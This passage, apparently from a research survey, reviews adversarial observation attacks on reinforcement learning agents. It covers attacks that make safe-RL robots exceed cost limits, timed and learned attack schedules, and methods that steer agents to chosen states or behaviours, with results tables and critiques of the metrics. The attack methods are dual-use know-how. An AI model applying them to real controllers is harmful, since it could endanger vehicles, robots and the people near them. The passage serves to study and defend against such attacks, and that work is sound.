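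Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that MAD lowered such agents' rewards but often failed to raise their costs. They suggest that the loss of reward may keep an agent away from dangerous areas. In one task, MAD raised the cost less than random noise did. They propose two attacks that use separate critics for cost and reward:

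- The maximum-cost attack picks the observation that maximises the expected Q_cost(s, a), with a drawn from π(· | ŝ).
- The maximum-reward attack does the same with Q_reward(s, a), so it is the ordinary critic attack with its sign reversed.

An attack can make an agent unsafe by raising its reward. Suppose the best policy within the cost limit earns a reward of 500. A policy that earns 550 must exceed the limit, because otherwise it would be the best policy within it. An attack that raises an optimal agent's reward must therefore make the agent unsafe, and an operator who monitors only the reward will see nothing wrong. This argument applies only if the agent is optimal and the perturbation budget is large enough to raise its reward. An imperfect agent could earn more and stay within the limit.

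Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises cost during training. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for speed but incur cost for going too fast or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe area. The l∞ budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged "ant". Each cell gives reward / cost, averaged over five training seeds with 50 episodes each.

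| Task | No attack | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

The maximum-reward attack raised both reward and cost in four of the six tasks, but reward fell sharply in the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. One likely reason is that the theory assumes an attacker who plans over the whole episode, while the practical attack uses critics that estimate how the victim would perform without further attacks. In Drone-Circle, a version of MAD that attacks only in high-risk states did better than both new attacks, with a cost of 29 and a reward of 635.

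Total cost can also understate the damage if an attack ends the episode early, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* warns. A robot that breaks a rule on 100 of 1,000 steps has a higher total cost than one that breaks it on 20 steps and crashes at step 50, but the second robot's violation rate is four times as high. The paper therefore reports the cost per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside the total.

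Teams of agents complicate the attack because the other agents can compensate for the compromised ones. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes the MinMax attack for this case. The attacker first looks for harmful actions for the compromised agents, assuming that the others will respond, within set limits, in the way that most reduces the critic's score. It then searches for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that bring their actions close to those targets. The critic can estimate cost or reward, as in Liu and colleagues' attacks.

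On a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, three of them compromised, the cost version of MinMax raised one team's total cost from 0 to 21.4 and left its reward slightly above normal. The single-agent maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 18.6, while random noise and MAD caused none. Both critic-based results had standard deviations of more than 9, so MinMax's advantage over the older attack is uncertain. Against a team trained with a different algorithm, whose cost was already 66.1 without an attack, random noise raised the cost to 128.8 and MinMax raised it to 129.8. The two attacks differed in their effect on the team's reward, which fell from 526 to 497 under random noise but rose to 538 under MinMax.

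## Does the attacker need to act at every time step?

Most of the attacks described so far alter every observation, even at the many steps where a wrong action would not reduce the victim's reward. An attacker who could identify the few steps that matter would need less computation and give a detector fewer altered inputs to find. From 2017, researchers looked for ways to lower the attack rate, the share of steps perturbed, without reducing the damage.

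Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem. In an episode of L steps, the attacker must

minimise R(s̄₁, …, s̄_L), where s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ and Σ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here R is the victim's expected return, sₜ is the true observation and δₜ is the perturbation. The switch bₜ is 1 on the steps the attacker chooses to perturb and 0 on all others. The number of attacks allowed, Γ, is much smaller than L.

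An exact search is infeasible. Choosing whether to attack at each of L steps gives 2^L possible schedules. Even with exactly 5 attacks in 400 steps, there are about 83 billion schedules, and the attacker must still choose the perturbations. The attacker also cannot optimise each step separately, because each attack changes the states the victim reaches afterwards and therefore the best time for the next attack.

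### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, the strategically timed attack. At each step, the attacker computes the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

and attacks only if c(s) is at least a threshold β. The reasoning is that if a well-trained policy gives every action a similar probability, the choice probably matters little. If it strongly favours one action, a different one would probably lose reward.

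For DQN, the attacker again applies a softmax to the Q-values, with a temperature of 1. Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so c is about 0.07. Q-values of 2, 0 and −2 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so c is about 0.85. With β = 0.5, the attacker acts only in the second state.

The perturbation pushes the victim towards its least preferred action, whereas the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues mostly promotes the runner-up. Lin and colleagues compute it with an optimiser that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers, and stop once the l∞ change is below 0.007, or just under two grey levels. (They use the same optimiser in their "enchanting attack", which lures an agent to a chosen state.)

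"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested A3C and DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. The attacker perturbs an observation only when the gap between the agent's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold β, so varying β changes the attack rate. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

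About three quarters of the attacks were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues did not try attacking a random 25% of the time steps, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the rule for choosing when to attack.

### Timing by value, and reusing old perturbations

Kos and Song compared timed and blind attacks on their A3C Pong agent. The timed attacker applied FGSM with ε = 0.001 only when the agent's critic gave the current frame a value V(s) above 1.4, in order to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring. It made about 120 injections per episode. A blind attacker that perturbed every tenth frame made about 125 and did far less damage. The number of injections was almost the same, so the difference in damage must come from their timing.

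The value function V(s) is an odd basis for choosing when to attack, because it estimates how well the game is going rather than how much depends on the next move. In Pong, the value should be high once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, but an attack at that moment can't make the agent lose the point.

Kos and Song also computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and added it, unchanged, to the next nine. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, presumably because neighbouring frames are so similar that the same perturbation affects the policy in the same way. It cuts gradient computations by 90%, but the attacker still perturbs every frame. The blind attacker computed perturbations just as often but failed because it left the nine frames in between clean, which gave the agent time to recover.

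Reusing old perturbations also helps attackers who lack access to gradients. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that the perturbation from the previously attacked frame sometimes fooled the policy without further search.

### A strong preference may not mean high stakes

The gap c depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a game by 10 changes the Q-values 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 to 20, 19 and 18. The agent plays exactly as before, but c rises from 0.07 to 0.58, so with β = 0.5 the attacker now strikes in a state where the choice of action hardly matters. Dividing the rewards by 10 changes the Q-values 2, 0 and −2 to 0.2, 0 and −0.2. This lowers c from 0.85 to 0.13, so the attacker skips the important state.

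With DQN, an attacker could avoid this by ranking states by the raw gap, max Q − min Q. Rescaling the rewards multiplies every raw gap by the same factor, so the top quarter of states stays the same. The raw gap is also the critic's estimate of how much return the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and then playing normally.

A3C agents output probabilities, so the scale of the rewards matters less, but c then depends on how sharply training has concentrated those probabilities. Duplicate actions also distort c. A Pong agent that is certain to move up but splits its probability equally between the two "up" actions has a c of only 0.5.

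Qu and colleagues encountered the scale problem with a similar rule. They attack when the entropy of the action probabilities falls below a threshold. This entropy is 1 when all actions are equally likely and near 0 when the policy is almost certain; the two example states above have entropies of 0.997 and 0.40. As they raised the threshold in Pong and Seaquest, DQN agents seemed more robust than PPO agents until it was close to 1. They explain that after a softmax converted DQN's Q-values to probabilities, far fewer of its frames fell below any given threshold. The DQN agents looked robust partly because they were attacked less often. Two agents should therefore be compared at the same attack rate rather than at the same threshold.

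In Qu and colleagues' most striking result, changing a single pixel in each of six frames, about 1% of an average episode of 535 frames, lowered a DQN agent's Breakout score from 224 to 13.7. Breakout is an easy target because the player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six well-placed errors are about enough to end the game. The 1% also isn't comparable to Lin and colleagues' 25%, because Qu and colleagues let their one pixel take any brightness, while Lin and colleagues could change every pixel but only by about two grey levels.

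In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report a more basic problem with Lin and colleagues' rule. They ran it on an A3C driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and found that it tended to select steps on a straight stretch of road. The agent earns more reward there, so it strongly prefers to steer straight, but a brief error is easy to correct. The dangerous moments came later, near a corner, where the car was already unstable. No function of the current action probabilities can reliably distinguish these two situations, because they differ in what happens over the next few steps.

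### Looking a few steps ahead

The critical point attack, from Sun and colleagues, predicts those steps. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. During the attack, it does the following at each step:

1. Predict the state the victim will reach in M steps if left alone.
2. For every possible sequence of N wrong actions, predict the state after M steps instead.
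3. Compare the two outcomes with a damage function written for the task. For TORCS, this is the car's distance from the centre of the road.
4. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, mislead the victim into that sequence. Otherwise, wait one step and start again.

In TORCS, Sun and colleagues set N to 1 and M to 3 and tried 200 steering angles. In one example, the attacker found no angle dangerous enough at step 36, but at step 64 it found one that it predicted would put the car in danger by step 67. When they checked such predictions in the simulator, 81.5% were correct.

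The search grows quickly with N. Two wrong actions in a row would mean 40,000 combinations of angles, and three would mean 8 million. The attacker also needs about 20 million frames to train the predictor. For the Atari games, Sun and colleagues predicted the contents of the console's memory because the screen image didn't directly give measurements such as the ball's position. Schott and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues' rule, by contrast, needs one forward pass through the victim's network.

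The damage function is the other weak point, since someone has to write one for each task. Sun and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two outcomes, so an attack that moved a badly placed car back to the centre of the road would also count as damage. This should rarely happen if the victim drives well.

### Learning when to attack

For their antagonist attack, which needs no damage function, Sun and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, the antagonist outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a target action. If the number is above 0.5 and the antagonist has attacks left, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the target action.

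Sun and colleagues compared the methods on A3C victims by counting the attacks each needed for a similar effect:

| Task | Lin and colleagues' rule | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |

The Atari counts appear to be per ball, not per game. In Pong, 6 attacks made up 9% of the steps, which implies a stretch of about 67 steps. Making an agent lose 21 to 0 would then take about 42 critical point attacks.

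On four MuJoCo tasks with PPO victims, the antagonist needed 1 attack for Hopper, 2 for an inverted pendulum, 3 for Walker2d and 5 for HalfCheetah. Sun and colleagues don't state the budget ε for any of these attacks. A single large enough false reading can drastically change what a robot does, so these counts can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' results on Hopper and Walker2d, where the attacker acted at every step but within a small fixed budget.

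In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) adapted the antagonist to attack a simulated car turning left across traffic. They rewarded the antagonist only for collisions, so that it wouldn't just learn to slow the car down. Its input also included the victim's intended action and the number of attacks remaining, and training episodes ended as soon as it had used them all.

They compared this adversary with one that chose its target actions in the same way but attacked at every step. The table gives the collision rate over 100 episodes and the mean number of attacks per episode for attacks using FGSM perturbations. SAC and TD3 are training algorithms for continuous actions, and FNI-RL is designed for safe driving.

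| Victim | No attack | Attack at every step | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98%, 17.4 attacks | 96%, 2.5 attacks |
| SAC | 0% | 94%, 20.1 attacks | 88%, 2.7 attacks |
| TD3 | 20% | 100%, 17.4 attacks | 94%, 2.0 attacks |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100%, 16.7 attacks | 94%, 2.8 attacks |

The victims and the perturbation method are the same in each row, so the comparison is fair. The learned timing loses at most 6 percentage points while using about a sixth to an eighth as many attacks. Fan and colleagues also let an adversary overwrite the car's acceleration directly, which took between 1.6 and 3.9 interventions per episode, about as many as the learned attack. False observations at the right moments were thus nearly as effective as direct control of the acceleration. These results come from one manoeuvre with episodes of at most 30 steps, and Fan and colleagues leave longer drives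 to future work.

A tight limit on the number of attacks makes the adversary harder to train. If it uses its few attacks on a driving policy at the wrong moments, the car drives on safely and the adversary gets no reward to learn from. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) addresses this by first training a network to imitate successful attacks from earlier adversaries. The new adversary is penalized for departing from that network's choices, and the penalty shrinks as the adversary's results improve. The paper reports more collisions and steadier training than with earlier methods.

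A learned attack schedule doesn't always outperform a simple periodic one. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) studies a related attack that jams a controller's sensor signal instead of falsifying it. Against a conventional controller for a simulated quadrotor, a learned schedule needed an average of 0.65 seconds of jamming per failure, compared with 0.92 for bursts at regular intervals and 1.83 for a greedy rule. But against some controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the regular bursts beat the learned schedule because they happened to coincide with the controller's sensor readings. Tests of a timing method should therefore include a simple periodic attack.

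### What an attack rate leaves out

The attack rate, or share of steps attacked, depends on the length of the episode, which a successful attack often shortens. Fan and colleagues say their attack acts on about 10% of steps, which matches three attacks in an episode of the maximum 30 steps. But the adversary that attacked the PPO driver at every step made only 17.4 attacks on average, so those episodes lasted about 17 steps. If episodes under the learned attack were equally short, its average of 2.5 attacks would be about 14% of steps. Reporting the number of attacks as well as the rate avoids this ambiguity.

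A perturbation can also affect decisions after the time step at which the attacker acts, which the attack rate doesn't measure. If an attacker alters every tenth Atari frame before a DQN agent stacks the last four frames as its input, 40% of the agent's decisions depend on an altered frame. One test in *ARB4WM* perturbs every n-th frame observed by agents built on world models, to find the lowest frequency that destabilises them.

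The harm done by attacking at a given rate depends on how strong each attack is. SHIFT, a diffusion-based attack that replaces a frame with a plausible false scene, significantly lowered the agent's reward even at low attack frequencies, though it did more damage at higher ones.

### When extra attacks help the victim

Attacking at every time step can be worse for the attacker than attacking selectively, even when computation and detection are no concern. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a grid world where the agent has to move right through one particular square to reach either the goal, worth +1, or a trap, worth −1. An untargeted attacker who acts at every step also pushes the agent away from moving right in that square, which makes it less likely to reach the trap. The best attacker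 lets the agent pass through the square and misleads it later.

Choosing when to attack is not always enough. In a second grid world, neither the victim's own policy nor the untargeted attack would move toward the trap, so no schedule of untargeted attacks leads there. The attacker has to choose the wrong action as well as the moment, as the antagonist does. An attacker that can choose the action loses nothing by acting at every step, since it can always select the one the victim would have taken anyway.

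Some experimental evidence suggests that fewer attacks can do more harm. When Fan and colleagues used PGD against the SAC driver, attacking at every step caused collisions in 79% of episodes, while the learned timing caused them in 98% with only 3.4 attacks on average. With FGSM, attacking at every step caused more collisions than the learned timing, so differences between the trained adversaries may explain part of the gap.

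*When to Intervene?* (2026) found a larger effect in a poisoning attack, where a malicious participant corrupts the joint training of a LunarLander agent. The damage score was 37 when the attacker interfered in every state, 92 when it interfered in a random 5.7% of states, and 148 when it chose about 5.7% of states by entropy. This ordering may not hold for a victim with fixed weights, because the poisoning attack corrupts the learning process.

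## Can an attacker steer an agent to a chosen state or behaviour?

Steering an agent is harder than lowering its return. Any harmful action can lower the return, but sending a delivery truck to the attacker's address, for example, requires many specific actions, each in the right place. In 2017, Lin and colleagues tried to achieve this kind of control with the enchanting attack, which lures an agent to a chosen state. Later attacks make the agent pursue a new goal or copy another agent's behaviour.

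### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The attacker picks a target state, in practice a screen image, and the number of steps H after which the victim should reach it. Lin and colleagues first plan as if the attacker held the joystick, then trick the victim into making the planned move:

1. Predict. A video prediction model, trained on recordings of the game, takes the current screen and a sequence of H actions and predicts the screen at the end.
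2. Plan. The attacker draws 2,000 action sequences at random and ranks them by the l2 distance between the predicted screen and the target. It keeps the best 400, refits the probability of each action to them, and draws again. This search is called the cross-entropy method, and it apparently runs for five rounds.
3. Perturb. The attacker takes the first action of the best sequence and computes a perturbation that makes the victim choose it, using the same Carlini–Wagner optimiser as the timed attack.
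4. Replan. The victim acts, the game moves on, and the attacker starts again from the new screen.

Suppose a game has six actions, each with a starting probability of one in six. If 300 of the best 400 sequences begin with "up", the next round draws "up" as the first action 75% of the time. This guidance is necessary because six actions over 40 steps allow about 10³¹ sequences. Even with it, five rounds require 10,000 predictions before the victim makes a move.

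Replanning lets the attack recover when a perturbation fails. A failed perturbation leaves the victim in a state that the plan did not include, where the remaining planned actions may be useless.

The video model needs no information about the victim. The perturbation does, because the optimiser uses the victim's weights.

### What the enchanting test measured

Lin and colleagues generated their targets at random to avoid biasing the test. They let the agent play to one of ten points in an episode, from the start to 90% of the average episode length, and saved the game. They then played H random actions, with H between 1 and 120, and took the resulting screen as the target. After restoring the saved game, they ran the attack and counted it as a success if the final screen was within a normalised distance of 1 from the target.

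For H below 40, the success rate was over 70% in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. If each starting point gave one trial, that means at least 8 successes out of 10, and 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%.

The attack was less effective in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues say this is because both games have several random enemies, which made the video model less accurate. If the model predicts the wrong future, the attacker's plan can take the victim to the wrong place even when every perturbation causes the intended action. The success measure may also have contributed, because an enemy in a different position changes the image even when the player's submarine is where the attacker wanted it.

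Pixel distance measures how much two screens differ, regardless of whether the difference matters. In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, but its position decides who wins the point. Suppose a four-pixel ball, 100 grey levels brighter than the background, is in the wrong place on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. Eight pixels then differ by 100, so the l2 distance is 283. Lin and colleagues normalise by "the image resolution", which could mean the width or the number of pixels. Dividing by the width, 84, gives 3.4, a failure, while dividing by the number of pixels, 7,056, gives 0.04, an easy success. With the second reading, almost any two screens from the same game would pass, so the failures in Seaquest suggest that they used something closer to the first.

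The random targets are probably easier to reach than the ones a real attacker would choose. If a paddle moves up, down or not at all with equal probability, 40 random actions typically leave it only about 5 moves from where it started, so an unattacked agent might often end up near the target anyway. Lin and colleagues did not report how often it did, so it is unknown how much of the 70% is due to the attack. Each target is also certain to be reachable, because a sequence of actions has just reached it, whereas a crash at a particular junction may not be. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can make an agent follow short plans in predictable games, but weak evidence that an attacker can bring about a specific disaster.

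### Giving the agent a new goal

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) replaced the target state with the attacker's own reward function. This is more flexible, and the attacker can still target a particular state by giving a reward only there.

Their attacker trains a perturbation network, g, which takes the same four frames as the victim and outputs the change to add to them. The two networks together act as one DQN with values Q(x + g(x), a). The attacker trains this combined network in the usual way, but on the attacker's reward r_A and with the victim's weights frozen. The loss to minimise is

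[r_A + γ max Q′(x′ + g(x′), a′) − Q(x + g(x), a)]²

where x′ is the next input, the maximum is over the next action a′, and Q′ is a periodically updated copy of the combined network. The gradient passes back through the victim to g, so the attacker needs the victim's weights during training. The attacker also needs the same game to practise on. During the attack, one pass through g produces the perturbation, with no gradient or search. A separate planner is unnecessary because g has learned from the long-term results of its perturbations.

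Tretschk and colleagues tested the method on eight DQN agents trained to win at Pong. The attacker's reward was 1 whenever the ball hit the middle 20% of the opponent's edge of the screen, regardless of where the opponent's paddle was. Without an attack, the victims collected about 100 of this reward over 40,000 frames. Under attack, they collected about as much as agents trained from scratch for the attacker's reward.

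The l2 budget was about 2.8, equivalent to changing every input value by roughly four grey levels. Tretschk and colleagues describe the perturbations as visible but too weak to interfere with a human player. Results varied more with larger budgets, which they attribute to unstable training.

Matching an agent trained for the new goal is a demanding standard, but that goal was close to the old one. Both require returning the ball, and the victims already hit the middle fairly often. Tretschk and colleagues tested no other game or reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could impose a goal that needs quite different skills.

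Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, adapted from Behzadan and Munir's 2017 work. A separate DQN, trained for the attacker's reward, picks an action, and a targeted version of FGSM tries to make the victim take it. Against five victims they had trained themselves, this attack induced the desired action 86% to 95% of the time and earned about as much reward as the perturbation network. Against three ready-made agents from OpenAI, it succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time and earned much less, although the perturbation network still worked. The researchers suspect that longer training and a different exploration schedule had made the OpenAI agents more robust to FGSM.

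### One mask for each action

*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) specifies the target as a complete policy, which the attacker can train or write by hand. The attack computes one fixed pattern, or mask, for each action in advance. Adding the mask for "left" to any screen should make the victim move left.

To compute the masks, the attacker needs the victim's weights and a recording of it playing, 10,000 observations in the experiments. For each action a, the attacker looks for the mask δₐ that maximises the average over the recording of

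log π(a | o + δₐ, earlier frames) − α‖δₐ‖₂

with no pixel changing by more than ε. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the mask faint. During play, the target policy looks at the true screen and chooses an action, and the attacker adds the corresponding mask. This is fast enough for real-time use. The attacker changes only the newest frame because Hussenot and colleagues assume that it can intercept the agent's input but can't rewrite the earlier frames in its memory.

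They attacked DQN agents to make them play like Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. They chose these games because Rainbow scores higher in them. An attack that merely disrupts the victim would normally lower its score, so a rise to Rainbow's level is good evidence that the victim is following the target policy. It isn't proof, since different policies can earn the same score.

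Hussenot and colleagues also counted how often the victim took the target action. In Space Invaders, it did so 85% of the time under one setting of CopyCAT, but the victim's score never reached Rainbow's. With ε of at least 0.04 (about ten grey levels) and a very small α, the victim took the target action over 99% of the time and its score matched Rainbow's. Targeted FGSM, also limited to the newest frame, peaked at around 75% in Space Invaders and did not match Rainbow's score in any of the three games.

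Raising the success rate per action from 85% to 99% makes a large difference, because behaviour depends on sequences of actions. If each attempt succeeds independently, the chance of getting ten target actions in a row is 6% at a success rate of 75%, 20% at 85%, and 90% at 99%. A single failure doesn't necessarily ruin the attack, since the target policy chooses its next action from whatever state the victim reaches, though it can't undo a lost life.

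In another test, both CopyCAT and FGSM could make an untrained DQN with random weights follow Rainbow's policy. The DQN had learned nothing about the games, so all the skill came from the target policy. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that untrained networks are easier to fool than trained ones.

To control an agent this way, the attacker needs a competent policy for the behaviour it wants. The method also requires a finite set of actions, so it doesn't directly apply to robots with continuous controls. Hussenot and colleagues report a preliminary version that computes masks on substitute networks when the victim's weights are unavailable, but it was less effective.

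### Learning from examples of the behaviour

An attacker may find it easier to recognise or demonstrate a behaviour than to write a reward function for it. RAT, a 2025 attack by Bai and colleagues, learns from labels showing which behaviour the attacker prefers. It can work in any environment, but according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024), it usually needs thousands of labelled sequences and the victim's weights.

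Yamabe and colleagues propose the Behaviour Imitation Attack (BIA), which needs only recordings of the desired behaviour. They treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the false observation ŝ, and the environment's response is whatever happens after the victim acts on it. The next state s′ then has probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

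An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker on this problem without using the victim's gradients. The reward comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the recordings. The attacker's reward is higher when the discriminator fails to distinguish them.

Yamabe and colleagues test a black-box attacker, who sees the victim's observations and actions, and a "no-box" attacker, who sees only the observations and has to judge the behaviour from the sequence of states. Both must feed the victim false observations over many practice episodes, which an operator might notice or prevent.

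Their main experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained each victim for one task, such as opening a window, and tried to force it to do the opposite. The l∞ budget was 0.3 on standardised observations, four to six times the budgets that Zhang and colleagues used on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. BIA used 20 recorded episodes, although four worked almost as well. The table gives the mean reward in the forced task over 50 episodes. Targeted PGD is a white-box attack that tries at each step to make the victim copy an agent trained for the forced task.

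| Forced task | Agent trained for it | Random noise | Targeted PGD | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 3,962 | 4,036 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 566 | 557 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,760 | 4,626 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,556 | 1,445 |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 897 | 1,092 | 3,316 | 3,041 |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 3,031 | 2,718 |
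| Press handle | 4,546 | 1,865 | 1,994 | 4,631 | 4,627 |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 4,268 | 4,193 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 2,043 | 1,906 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,336 | 3,123 |

In three tasks, black-box BIA earned at least 96% of the trained agent's reward, but in the window-opening task it earned only 13%. Meta-World gives partial credit, so these percentages aren't success rates. Random noise earned 41% in the handle-pressing task. Yamabe and colleagues also counted completed tasks and found the same trend.

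Hiding the victim's actions from the attacker made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the deterministic simulator, where the change from one state to the next contains most of the information about the action. The result may not hold for a real robot with noisy sensors and motors. Yamabe and colleagues also report that such attacks are less effective when the victim observes images.

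### Why steering is harder than lowering the return

The attacker can't choose the victim's actions freely. If the victim always takes the same action for a given observation, the actions available to the attacker in state s are

A(s) = {π(ŝ) : ŝ ∈ B(s)}

where B(s) is the set of permitted false observations. To reduce the return, the attacker needs a harmful action in this set at some important moment. To steer the victim, it needs a whole route on which each required action is in the set at the state where the victim must take it.

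If an attacker can make a car brake anywhere but turn right only on open roads, they can cause delays and perhaps a collision, but can't make the car turn into a particular side street. A larger budget ε adds false observations to B(s) and so can add actions to A(s), but also makes the attack easier to notice.

Lowering the victim's return is a form of steering in which the attacker's goal is the negative of the victim's reward. It is usually easier than inducing a chosen behaviour because many different failures lower the return. A chosen behaviour can also be easy to induce if it is close to what the victim already does, as with hitting the middle in Pong.

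Targeted PGD's poor results in the table are consistent with this account. The attack had access to the victim's weights and the target policy, yet it scored lower than BIA in all ten tasks. Yamabe and colleagues found that its loss remained high in several states along the way, so PGD had found no perturbation there that brought the victim's action close to the target. PGD also handles each step separately, whereas BIA learns from later outcomes and can guide the victim through states where the necessary actions are easier to induce. The perturbation network of Tretschk and colleagues has the same advantage, which may help explain its success against the OpenAI agents.

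Every attack struggled to make victims open the window, open the drawer or lock the door. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to a larger difference between the victim's normal behaviour and the forced behaviour in these tasks. That may not be the whole reason, because BIA was fairly successful at making a window-opening agent close the window but largely failed to make a window-closing agent open it, although both tasks involve the same two behaviours. Success probably also depends on which actions an attack can trick each victim into taking, and in which states the victim needs to take them.

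Yamabe and colleagues also attacked agents trained with a smoothing penalty, which discourages large changes in action when the observation changes slightly. This should shrink A(s) whatever the attacker's goal. When the target behaviour was closing the window, the best attack scored 4,505 against an undefended agent but only 485 against a smoothed one. Training the agent against an adversary that lowers its return was far less effective. The best attack still scored 4,270, so an agent that resists attacks on its return can still be vulnerable to steering.

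## What is the worst attack possible, and can it be learned?

Yamabe and colleagues trained their attacker by treating the victim as part of the environment and rewarding the attacker for reproducing recorded behaviour. If the attacker instead receives the negative of the victim's reward, its best strategy is the most damaging attack that the budget allows. The attacker can calculate this attack exactly in a small problem, but has to learn it by trial and error in a large one. Learning doesn't guarantee the worst case, but it has made simulated robots run backwards.

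### The attacker's decision problem

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, wrote the attack as an ordinary Markov decision process, meaning a problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. The two problems correspond as follows:

| | Victim's problem | Attacker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | s |
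| Action | a | a false observation ŝ from B(s) |
| Chance of reaching s′ | p(s′ \| s, a) | Σ π(a \| ŝ) p(s′ \| s, a), summed over a |
| Expected reward | r(s, a) | −Σ π(a \| ŝ) r(s, a), summed over a |

The attacker can treat the victim's neural network as part of its environment, just like the physics, as long as the same choice in the same state always gives each outcome the same probability. The victim's weights must therefore stay fixed, because if the victim kept learning, the attacker's environment would change while the attacker was learning it. A victim with memory also fits the model if the state includes the contents of its memory.

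The attacker could have goals other than the one in the last row of the table. Russo and Proutiere suggest making a controlled system oscillate, or rewarding the attacker for the energy the victim uses.

Zhang and colleagues proved the same equivalence in 2020 as part of their SA-MDP theory. In their version, the attacker may choose any state as the false observation, but a choice outside B(s) carries such a large penalty that the best attacker never makes it.

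### Why a worst attack exists

Let V(s) be the return that the victim can expect from state s under the worst possible attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The minimum is over the permitted false observations ŝ in B(s), the first sum is over the victim's actions a, and the second is over the next states s′. For each ŝ, the attacker works out how the victim would respond and averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state over the possible outcomes. It then picks the ŝ with the lowest average. V(s′) is the value of the next state when the attacker also chooses the worst observation at every later step.

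V appears on both sides, so the attacker solves the equation by repetition. It starts with a guess, such as V = 0 everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Zhang and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 0.5% of its original size. Since any starting guess converges this way, the equation has exactly one solution.

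The worst attack follows from the solution. In each state, the attacker shows the victim the observation that attains the minimum. The attacker gains nothing by randomising, and the same attack is worst from every starting state.

### What a critic gets wrong

The critic attacks on continuous policies also take later rewards into account, but they can still miss the worst attack. In this example, a game lasts at most two moves, γ = 0.9, and the attacker can trigger either action in either state. At the start, going left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, where the victim's usual action gives 3 and the other gives −10. Either action there ends the episode.

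Without an attack, the victim goes right and collects a reward of 3 one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A critic trained on this behaviour scores left as 1 and right as 2.7. An attacker who follows the critic therefore forces the victim left, and the victim still gets a return of 1.

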